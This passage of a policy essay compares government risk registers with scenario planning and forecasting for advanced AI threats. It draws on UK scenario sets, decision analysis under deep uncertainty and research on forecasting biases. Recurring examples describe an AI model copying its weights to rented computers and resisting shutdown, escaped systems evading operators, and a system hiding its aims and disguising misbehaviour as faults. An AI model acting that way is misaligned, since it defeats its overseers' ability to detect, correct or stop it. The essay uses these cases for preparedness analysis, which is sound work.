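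The pandemic is an awkward example for anyone who wants to replace lists with scenarios, because the register contained a detailed scenario, and Britain's reliance on that scenario was part of what went wrong. Officials needed several scenarios in which the disease behaved differently.

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of the method used for the 2019 assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which set out the resulting lessons for other organisations, recommended considering a range of scenarios, because different versions of a risk may need different capabilities. It also recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness, "with less focus on likelihood". Mengesha and colleagues write that official reviews concede that likelihood-based assessment "fails" for risks like those of AI, but the Academy didn't go that far.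 British officials had rightly expected a pandemic, so considering more versions of it would have helped them more than changing how they weighed likelihood.

The government has made some of these changes. The Academy reports that officials adopted many of its recommendations in the next assessment. The Cabinet Office says the pandemic scenario now accounts for all five routes by which a disease can spread, and the government has held the largest pandemic exercise in its history. But the register still sets out one reasonable worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office is reviewing whether to consider several, and will make any changes from 2027, six years after it commissioned the Academy.

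### Can a better list solve the problem?

A defender of lists could accept all this and reply that governments should write better ones by adding risks, updating the entries more often and including an entry for unknown risks. A good deal of evidence supports the defender.

Threat lists can grow. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, urged the government to look well beyond two years, and officials have since extended the horizon for non-malicious risks to five years. The Health Security Risk Assessment from Britain's health security agency, UKHSA, covers health threats in more detail than the national register does. The science department's AI register includes loss of control.

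Officials revise the classified assessment on a rolling basis, but the UK Government attributes several of the latest changes to events that had already happened. It added digital resilience failure after a global IT outage in July 2024, and an attack on water systems after reports of such attacks. It revised the entry on national power cuts after Spain and Portugal lost electricity in 2025. Learning from past events works well for hazards that strike somewhere else first or begin on a small scale, but less well if the first serious case is also the worst. The earlier rules did allow a department to propose a risk based on new research, so in principle it didn't need to wait for a disaster, but the research had to be good enough to support a score.

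The register's pandemic entry already covers an unknown threat, "Disease X", which is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Officials can score that entry because they know a great deal about pandemics in general. Enough pandemics have occurred to suggest a rough frequency, a new disease must spread by one of a few routes, and hospitals will need staff, beds and protective equipment whatever the pathogen is.

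An entry for "AI X", a serious emergency caused by an AI system in a way that nobody has foreseen, would be hard to write. Officials have no long record from which to estimate its frequency. They could list some ways in which such a system might do harm, but they would have little reason to think the list complete. The system might cut off electricity, steal money, deceive officials or do nothing visible for months. A department could score the entry 5 for impact and still not know what to buy, whom to train or what to look for. An entry for an unknown threat helps when officials know what kind of emergency to expect and lack only the details.

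The government partly addresses this by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, and it keeps national stockpiles and expert teams for use whatever the cause. If an AI system shut down the power grid, hospitals would need generators just as they would after a storm, so existing plans would be useful. But generators wouldn't help anyone find a copied model or make a foreign cloud provider switch it off. These plans also take effect when the harm begins, which may be late.

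In 2021 a House of Lords committee urged the government to build general resilience instead of trying to forecast and reduce risks one by one, according to a summary on PreventionWeb, *Preparing for extreme risks*. Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the same committee, that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office said the government agreed with the "spirit" of the report, but the government kept the risk register. That seems right. General resilience is a good aim, but a minister who wants more of it still has to decide whether to pay for generators or vaccines.

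The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has suggested a more modest change, which is to add a vulnerability assessment to each acute risk. Officials would record what protections exist and how well they work, what crisis plans and capabilities are in place, where the risk comes from, and how fast it would develop. They could do most of this without agreeing on a likelihood, so the assessment would suit AI better than the present scores do. It would also take much longer than choosing a number from one to five. To say how fast the self-copying model would develop into an emergency, and whether existing protections would stop it, an official would have to write a scenario that works through the events in order.

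## Why do scenarios suit risks whose nature and timing are uncertain?

Governments don't know what form harm from advanced AI will take or when it will come. With some other dangers, only one of these is uncertain. Before the year 2000, engineers knew to the second when old software might misread the date, but not which systems would fail. Planners know roughly what an influenza pandemic looks like, but can't say which decade will bring the next one.

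If officials know what form a risk will take but not when it will arrive, one good scenario may be enough. They can work through it, buy what they would need and keep watch. If they don't know the form, they need several scenarios that require different responses. Britain rightly expected a pandemic but prepared mainly for influenza, and the coronavirus required a different response.

### The argument in steps

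The case for using scenarios on new AI risks goes like this:

1. To rank threats, officials need a probability for each one.
2. Experts disagree too widely about new AI risks to supply those probabilities.
3. A scenario only has to be plausible.
4. Officials can judge what they would need in a given event without knowing when it will happen.

Therefore officials can prepare for a new AI risk by writing scenarios, even while they are unable to rank it.

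Disagreement between experts can make a ranking almost meaningless. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a model copying itself to rented computers at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Britain's risk register would place the lower estimate in its bottom likelihood band and the higher one in the same band as a pandemic. Officials could average the two and get about 5%, but neither expert would agree with that estimate.

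### How far apart are the experts?

Experts disagree even about how capable AI will be in 2030, which should be easier to predict than how dangerous it will be. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. The specialists expected mid-range performance, with AI doing well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, or perhaps professional tasks that take a month. But all of them considered a much wider range plausible. Some thought AI could be superintelligent by 2030, some thought progress could halt, and some doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

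The paper draws on nine interviews rather than a survey, and it reports the views of "some experts" without saying how many. The specialists' rough agreement on the middle still has some value, and a minister who had to bet could reasonably choose it. But the specialists had little confidence in their own predictions, and Hobbs and colleagues decided not to assign probabilities.

A simple calculation shows why confidence in forecasts of AI progress is low. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time, counted in human working time. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, reports in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that this length grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. It also cites earlier research that found a doubling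 time of about seven months. If the length doubles every seven months from February 2026, it will reach about two working years by the end of 2030. If it doubles every three months, it will reach thousands of working years, which seems implausible. If progress stops, it will stay at 12 hours. *AI Scenarios 2030* warns against extrapolating from any single benchmark, and this one covers only software.

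Estimating the probability of a disaster also requires guessing whether a capable system would escape control, whether anyone would notice, and how much damage it would do before someone stopped it.

### What can officials judge without a date?

A scenario writer can skip most of these guesses by starting from the event. If a model copies itself to rented computers, whether in 2027 or 2035, someone will have to trace it and someone will need the legal power to cut it off.

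But officials can't ignore timing altogether. A new law might take two years to pass, so officials should look for something quicker if the event is coming next spring, but they can wait for better information if it is ten years away. A specialist team that costs £5 million a year is cheap if the emergency comes soon, but the total reaches £100 million if it takes twenty years. The government's needs may also change in the meantime. For example, a power to cut off data centre customers would be much less useful if dangerous models could run on a laptop.

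A scenario can help officials decide what to prepare, but it's less useful for deciding when to start. If a government doesn't know when a risk will emerge, it makes sense to begin with whatever takes longest to build.

### Deciding under deep uncertainty

Planners use the term *deep uncertainty* when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how causes lead to effects. A casino can't predict the next spin of the roulette wheel, but it doesn't face deep uncertainty, because it knows every possible result and the odds of each.

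The Government Office for Science contrasts deep uncertainty with risk and writes that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. This seems too strong, because new evidence since 2023 led the office to rewrite its own scenario of disappointing AI progress. Data can at least narrow the range of plausible futures.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND set out a well-known method for such decisions, *Robust Decision Making*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts list candidate plans and everything they are unsure about, then use a computer model to calculate how each plan would do in a very large number of futures. They look for the futures in which a promising plan fails. Then they change the plan, often by adding a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and run the model again. The goal is a plan that does acceptably in many futures, even if it isn't the best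 plan in any of them. In an ordinary decision analysis, by contrast, analysts first agree on probabilities and then look for the plan with the best average result.

One way to compare plans is by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A is a legal power to shut down AI models on rented computers, with a team trained to use it. Measure B is a 24-hour incident centre with its own AI specialists. The first serious AI emergency could take three forms. The invented figures below show the losses each measure would avoid in each case, in billions of pounds.

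| Future | A avoids | B avoids | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself and spreads | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | 5 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| A faulty update disables AI systems nationwide | 5 | 40 | 35 | 0 |

One adviser thinks the self-copying model is the most likely emergency, and gives the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average losses avoided are then:

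- A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 56
- B: 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48

She recommends A. A colleague prefers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

- A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 39
- B: 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47

He recommends B. Both advisers have done the sums correctly, and a fairly small disagreement about one probability has reversed the decision.

The choice between the measures depends on *p*, the probability of the self-copying model. If the other two futures are equally likely, measure A avoids 5 + 85*p* on average and measure B avoids 45 + 5*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.5. If the other two futures are not equally likely, the break-even value of *p* still lies between about 0.47 and 0.53.

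The minister only needs to know whether the probability of a self-copying model is above or below about a half. Two experts who put it at 10% and 40% should both choose B, even though their estimates differ by a factor of four.

The minister could also set probabilities aside and choose the measure whose largest regret is smaller. B's largest regret is 40 and A's is 45, so she would choose B. But her choice would still depend on guesses about losses. If A avoided losses of 96 in the first future rather than 90, B's largest regret would rise to 46 and she would choose A.

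Lempert and colleagues would also tell her to look for a better option than either A or B. If she can spend half the money on each measure, and half the money buys half the benefit, the mixture avoids losses of 70, 27.5 and 22.5. Its largest regret is 22.5, about half that of A or B. This depends on each measure still being useful at half size, which could be true of an incident centre but might not be true of a law.

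The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the figures in the table. Planners can use Robust Decision Making for water supply because engineers have good models of rivers and reservoirs. No one has a comparable model of an AI system escaping control, so the 90 is about as doubtful as the 0.6. For AI, governments mostly use a handful of written scenarios and the judgement of the people who read them.

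### Britain's five worlds

The Government Office for Science published five such scenarios in June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It hopes all departments will use them as a common starting point. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. A high security score means that people can control AI systems and that misuse is rarer and less severe.

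| World in 2030 | What AI can do | Capability | Security | Main security problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many digital tasks, but not long, open-ended ones | 1 | 4 | Frequent cyber attacks, mostly contained, and fake media that erode trust in elections |
| Open Frontier | The same, and freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best | 1 | 2 | Long automated cyber attacks, and some AI systems that escape their operators |
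| Augmented Growth | Most tasks of a remote worker, usually with a person in charge | 3 | 5 | Countries that may be secretly breaking shared safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same, but AI replaces many workers | 3 | 4 | Serious misuse, and dependence on two American companies |
| Take-Off | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than experts | 5 | 1 | A leading system that hides its aims and already controls critical systems |

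The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five uncertainties and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, leaving 13, then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office kept this framework, rewrote the evidence, and made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

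The scenarios include no new action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and see what difference it makes. The office recommends three exercises:

- *Backcasting:* Officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.
- *Stress testing:* They put a proposed policy into all five worlds and look for the places where it fails.
- *Shocks:* They ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. One of the office's examples is that the safety checks agreed with AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general system for every possible use.

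Stress-testing measure A, the shutdown power, against the scenarios shows officials when they would need it and what could prevent them from using it. In Slow Burn they would rarely use it, since AI agents cause trouble mostly by deleting files or falling for tricks. In Open Frontier they would need it badly, because escaped systems gather resources and evade shutdown. But Chinese models dominate most of the world outside the United States and Europe, and many of the computers would be abroad. In Transformation Economy, Britain relies increasingly on cloud providers in Europe, so a British order might not reach the machines. In Take-Off, the leading system makes its own misbehaviour look like isolated faults, so officials might never realise that they should use the power.

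The test suggests two changes to the policy: agreements with other governments and a way to recognise the emergency. The officials found these without a probability or a date, but they needed scenarios that differed in the right ways. One of the changes came from Open Frontier, a scenario in which some AI systems escape control while AI is still below human level. The Ottawa workshop had no scenario like it.

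### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science had its earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), ready in time for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. That set deliberately contained no largely favourable world, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. The 2026 set includes Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

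The scenario "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn". The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint completely, since companies would keep finding uses for existing systems even if AI improved slowly. The office also merged two scenarios about very advanced AI into "Take-Off". One of them, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", had scored 4 out of 5 for safety, while "Take-Off" scores 1 for security.

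The merger removed a useful kind of scenario, and no world in the 2026 set now contains superhuman AI that people can control. A department worried about a hostile state controlling a superhuman system would have to write its own scenario or borrow one of the two worlds of this kind from the Ottawa workshop.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is how capable AI will be in 2030. They describe four trajectories:

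- *Progress stalls:* AI stays at about its level of late 2025. It does tasks that take people hours, but it makes mistakes and needs a lot of help.
- *Progress slows:* AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- *Progress continues:* AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction.
- *Progress accelerates:* AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own plans.

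They score AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, and add two variations to each trajectory. In one variation, AI advances quickly but only in digital work. A security planner could use these details to rule threats in or out. For example, a system that cannot operate a robot needs human help in a laboratory.

The OECD scenarios leave out who owns the systems, whether people can control them and what criminals do with them, so an official testing an emergency plan would find the British set more useful. But the British set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score describes AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026. AI has improved since October 2025, when the evidence in the OECD paper ends, so a stall now would leave AI at a higher level than the paper describes. A stall is still possible, and a government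 that spent heavily in expectation of rapid progress would want to have considered it.

The other three trajectories match the British ones closely, sometimes almost word for word. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two documents come from overlapping groups of people, who may share the same blind spots. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, is among the experts whom the Government Office for Science thanks for advice or review. One of the nine specialists in the OECD interviews works at the AI Security Institute, which helped to write the British set.

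### Studying the conditions that produce threats

Scenario writers can describe only the forms of harm they can imagine. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, suggest a partial solution in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They propose that governments study both particular threats and how AI changes the technical conditions in which people create threats.

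They give two reasons for using scenarios. It is often easier to warn about a whole class of threats than to work out in detail how an enemy would build one. And a government that deals with threats one at a time may think it is safe once it finishes the list, even though AI is changing many things at once.

One condition Generous and colleagues examine is the cost of trying out ideas. Suppose a country wants a new mathematical method for breaking codes. They estimate that half a dozen experts might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea. They say AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each of those ideas were far worse than the experts' idea, the search might still be worth paying for, provided someone can cheaply check whether an idea works.

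The speed of AI progress is also uncertain. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s, so a security analyst who relied on the trend would have been wrong by about half a century.

Officials could apply this approach to an existing threat list by asking what has kept each threat rare. If an attack is rare because it requires many experts and years of failed attempts, and an attacker can easily check the result, AI may make the attack much more common. If it is rare because the attacker needs uranium, AI makes less difference. Officials can do this before anyone has described the particular weapon, which is an advantage over a scenario.

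Generous and colleagues don't say how many of the thousand ideas would be any good. They also cite AI's discovery of nearly 400,000 new materials as a sign of faster progress, but such claims are sometimes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a review of 43 other materials that researchers had presented as AI-driven discoveries, which found that none was new. The Los Alamos paper also recommends a large new AI computing facility for laboratories like its authors' own, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

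This approach also leaves a government without a plan. An official may learn that code-breaking is getting cheaper, but she would have to write a scenario to find out whom to call when a code is broken.

### Does "plausible" conceal a probability?

A sceptic could object that scenario planners still make judgments about probability. Calling a scenario plausible means that its probability is above some minimum, and planners who choose five scenarios treat every other possibility as negligible.

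The British scenarios support this objection. The Government Office for Science says that estimating their likelihood is outside the scope of its report. Yet it judged likelihood, without attaching numbers, when it rewrote "AI Disappoints" because complete disappointment was unlikely, and when it set adoption in "Slow Burn" at "the lowest plausible level".

Departments then add their own weights to the scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted them, it assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it wanted to study how the health system would use advanced AI and not whether advanced AI would exist. It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which gave the two slow-progress scenarios a weight of zero in that exercise.

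Planners sometimes leave out a future that they consider likely. *The future of AI* presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out the possibility that powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy makers. That choice is reasonable for a planner preparing for misuse, but the scenarios would mislead a minister deciding whether to ban such models, because every scenario with freely downloadable models would also include large-scale misuse.

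The result also depends on how many scenarios describe each future. In the worked example, suppose the minister treats the three futures as equally likely and averages the results. A avoids losses of about 33 on average and B about 47, so B is better. Now suppose an author who is fascinated by self-copying models writes three versions of that future, one with a cloud provider at home, one with a provider abroad and one with stolen computers, and the losses avoided are the same in each. Across the five scenarios, A avoids 56 on average and B avoids 48, so A is now better. The effect is the same as giving the self-copying model a probability of 60%. The Government Office for Science suggests that departments might prioritise actions common to more than one of its worlds. A department that does this is counting scenarios, and the count depends partly on how the office divided up the future.

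Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret avoids this problem, since extra copies of a future don't change the largest regret. But a single extreme scenario can then decide the choice. If someone adds a future in which A avoids losses of 100 and B avoids none, B's largest regret rises to 100 and the rule favors A, however far-fetched that future is. The choice then depends on whether the planners consider the added future plausible.

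Scenario planners do use probabilities, but they can often manage with much rougher ones than a ranking requires, and they can say how rough. If a measure costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, it is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above 0.1%. For this measure, "plausible" can mean "more likely than one in a thousand". An expert who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 10% can therefore agree to buy the measure without settling their disagreement.

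This also shows the method's limit. If the measure costs £500 million, the chance has to be above 5% to justify it, and the same two experts no longer agree on what to do. More scenarios wouldn't help them, because they disagree about the probability itself. They could try to estimate it, as the appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* does by including probability assessments with its three-year projections. A government deciding whether to spend the £500 million has to judge which expert is closer to the truth.

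## When do scenarios mislead, and how can forecasts correct them?

When experts can't agree on how likely an event is, they may base their judgment on a good story. Details such as the payment card and the engineer's innocent explanation help officials find gaps in a plan, but also make the event feel more likely than it is.

### Why detail misleads

The story of the model that copies itself to rented computers has roughly five steps:

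1. A company gives an unreleased model a login to its cloud accounts.
2. The model tries to copy its weights to outside computers.
3. The transfer finishes before anyone stops it.
4. The model rents chips from a foreign provider.
5. The copy keeps running after the company tries to shut it down.

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Every step is more likely than not, but the whole story probably won't happen. If the writer adds a sixth step at 70%, in which an engineer mistakes the traffic for a colleague's dataset, the story becomes easier to picture, but its probability falls to about 12%.

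The threat can still be more likely than the story, because a model could escape in other ways. Suppose there are twenty other independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, slightly more than the probability of the five-step story. Few officials would worry about any one of the twenty. A single vivid scenario can therefore lead them to overestimate the route it describes and underestimate the overall danger.

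Professional forecasters make this mistake too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results the next year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group's average estimate of the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14%. Another group's average estimate that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

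An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. But the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. A similar but weaker effect appeared in a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average probability estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

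Each group in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Although all the estimates were tiny, the error matters when the possible loss is large, because an expensive measure may be worth buying at a probability of 0.47% but not at 0.14%.

Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made the mistake. The error rate was 25% when the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and 11% with both changes. An official could apply the same method to the self-copying model by asking at how many of 100 companies each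 step would happen if they all gave a model that login for a year.

### When experts imagine too many futures

Scenario consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim on experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan described the results on Econlib (2006). Tetlock had the experts work through many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The Canadian scenarios grew increasingly specific. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States.

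Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had raised their probability for each outcome without lowering the others to compensate. They had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

The people most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Tetlock's foxes are open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, and his "hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise they probably knew enough to make each story convincing and were open-minded enough to believe it, while the hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories.

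A high estimate can be reasonable even if the event never happens. In 1995, for example, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. But estimates that total 158% are wrong whatever happens. A planner could divide each one by 1.58, which would turn a 30% chance into 19% and bring the total back to 100%. This would not correct the estimates if the experts had inflated those for vivid outcomes more than those for dull ones, because the vivid outcomes would still be rated too likely relative to the rest.

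In the fault-tree experiment, people paid too little attention to causes that the diagram left out. Tetlock's experts gave too much weight to possibilities they had described in detail. Lists and scenarios can both distort judgment, and adding more scenarios may make the distortion worse.

### The Brookings critique

Montgomery and Nelson (2020) applied this psychology to AI and national security in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They worried about "futurethink", their word for using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. Governments turned to it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which an official investigation blamed partly on a failure of imagination.

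In ordinary risk analysis, people round small probabilities down to zero and consider only outcomes they already know. Focusing on what *could* happen avoids some of these faults but introduces others. Officials may plan around the first scenario they see, or accept the one that fits what they already believe. If a scenario is frightening enough, they may stop thinking about its probability.

One of their examples is the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity in a war over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and complain that it draws attention away from more likely dangers. One of those dangers is an AI that deliberately seizes power, so their critique isn't an argument for ignoring loss of control.

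Montgomery and Nelson recommend several precautions:

- Commission a varied set of scenarios, including commonplace ones.
- Change as little about the world as the story needs, and avoid sudden technical breakthroughs.
- Assume that governments and enemies adopt AI slowly and imperfectly, as organisations usually do.
- State openly which ideas come from science fiction.
- Involve people who know the technology, and include threats that already exist.

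Most of this is good advice for any scenario writer, but the rule about breakthroughs is risky for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. A writer who stayed close to what seemed realistic would have made the same mistake. A minister also can't tell from the other precautions which of five well-made scenarios is most likely.

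### Does a readiness test need a probability?

A planner might reply that these biases don't matter when a scenario only tests readiness. A school can hold a fire drill without believing a fire is likely, and a locked door found during the drill is a problem even if the chance of a fire is low. The missing phone number in the self-copying story is worth fixing for the same reason.

The reply is right about what a test finds. Montgomery and Nelson themselves praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials disagreed about what to do. Those findings would be useful in many epidemics.

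However, someone has to choose which drill to hold and which gaps to spend money on closing. An official who has just spent a day in a drill about a rogue AI will probably want to spend money on that threat. Leaving the probability out of the scenario doesn't prevent this, because she will assume one herself, perhaps without noticing.

American nuclear planning shows how preparing for a scenario about one danger can increase another. Montgomery and Nelson cite an estimate that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

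Fiction can have the same effect. President Reagan asked about the security of nuclear command systems after seeing the film *WarGames*, and President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Both responses may have been sensible anyway. But a novelist chose the subject of Clinton's spending, and a less dramatic danger might have deserved the money more.

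### Turning scenarios into questions

If officials are going to guess at probabilities anyway, they could do so openly and check the results. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios give officials a wide view of possible futures but no way to tell which one is coming. Forecasters can estimate probabilities, but only for narrow questions, and even the best do little better than chance three to five years ahead.

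Scoblic and Tetlock therefore suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions about early indicators of each long-term scenario. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, one of their questions was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question has to be so clear that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant, which rules out questions like "Will China become more aggressive?"

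Intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since at least the 1960s. But with a plain list, analysts who have imagined an attack tend to see signs of it everywhere. Precise forecasting questions leave them less room to do so, especially if some cover evidence against the scenario. Forecasts can also change before anything has happened, which gives officials more time.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a version of this at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote three scenarios for 2025:

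- *Tense Economic-Security Balance:* The AI industry booms while tension between the United States and China rises.
- *Virtually Integrated:* The industry booms, tension falls, and much of the work is remote.
- *Domestic & Securitized:* Tension rises, the industry declines, and AI companies depend more on military money.

They broke each scenario down into trends that would come before it and found statistics for each trend. For rising tension, they used trade, visas, American public opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could then predict the statistics.

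Page and colleagues looked for places where the forecasters expected a break with the past. They projected each statistic forward from its history, measured the gap between this projection and the crowd's forecast, and divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which they expected the value to fall. For example, the forecasters expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9. The other three statistics scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for rising tension was about 0.6.

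They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and the two countries were in a trade dispute, which looks most like the first scenario. One success doesn't prove much, though, and a simple average of the scores for each scenario would have put *Virtually Integrated* first. By far the largest score, 5.2, was for growth in remote software jobs during the pandemic, and it supported that scenario. They decided against combining the trends into a single score because errors in choosing and weighting them would have had too much influence. This was wise, but it left the method dependent on their judgment.

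Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman present a newer version of the method in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus. They choose questions by how much a decision maker would learn from the answer, and rewrite the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

### Five questions about a model that copies itself

The self-copying scenario could be turned into the following questions. "The three companies" are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

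| Question | What counts as yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will Britain's AI Security Institute or METR report that an AI model copied itself out of a protected test network in at least half of its attempts? | At least ten attempts, each success ending with a working copy. Tests in which people gave the model the password don't count. |
| 2. By 30 June 2027, will any of the three companies confirm that its AI agents can rent outside computing power without a person approving each purchase? | A statement in a company document. Reports from unnamed employees don't count. |
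| 3. During 2027, will any of the three companies disclose that a model exceeded its permissions for more than 72 hours before staff noticed? | The company gives the times when the behaviour began and when staff found it. |
| 4. By 31 December 2027, will Britain and another country publish an agreement to cut off cloud customers at each other's request in an AI emergency? | The text is on a government website and mentions AI. A general treaty on cybercrime doesn't count. |
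| 5. By 31 December 2027, will at least two of the three companies publish an outside audit finding that no single account can export a model's complete weights? | The auditor is named, and the audit covers unreleased models. |

A yes to any of the first three questions would make the scenario more likely, and a yes to question 5 would make it less likely. A yes to question 4 would hardly change the chance that a model copies itself, but would make the copy easier to shut down.

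To update, an official needs to judge how strongly each answer is connected with the scenario. Suppose a model copies itself by the end of 2028 in 40 of 1,000 possible futures, or 4%. Suppose also that the answer to question 1 is yes in 24 of those 40 futures and in 192 of the other 960. A model then copies itself in 24 of the 216 futures with a yes, so a yes would raise the probability from 4% to about 11%. By the same reasoning, a no would lower it to about 2%.

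She can update her estimate before the answer arrives in June. At the start, the chance of a yes is 216 in 1,000, or about 22%. If new research leads forecasters to raise this to 60%, her estimate for the scenario becomes 0.6 × 11.1% + 0.4 × 2.0%, or about 7.5%. This assumes that the research matters only because of what it shows about question 1.

The 24 and the 192 are guesses, and experts who disagree about the scenario will probably disagree about them too, but at least they will be arguing about specific numbers. The official also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. One well-documented incident might lead to a yes on both questions 2 and 3, and treating those answers as independent warnings would exaggerate the danger.

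The answers to several of the questions depend on what companies choose to publish. A "no" to question 3 might just mean that a company kept quiet. A government could avoid part of this problem by having its own staff answer the questions in private, with access to information that companies don't release.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with dates and numbers that other people could check. In it, a fictional company automates its own programming and then, during 2027, develops superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", whereas most scenario planners say they aren't predicting anything.

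Readers still took the scenario to be more certain than its authors did. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. A story can show only one date for AGI, so readers tend to remember 2027.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In an update to the post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said a preliminary analysis of data up to July gave a figure closer to 75%.

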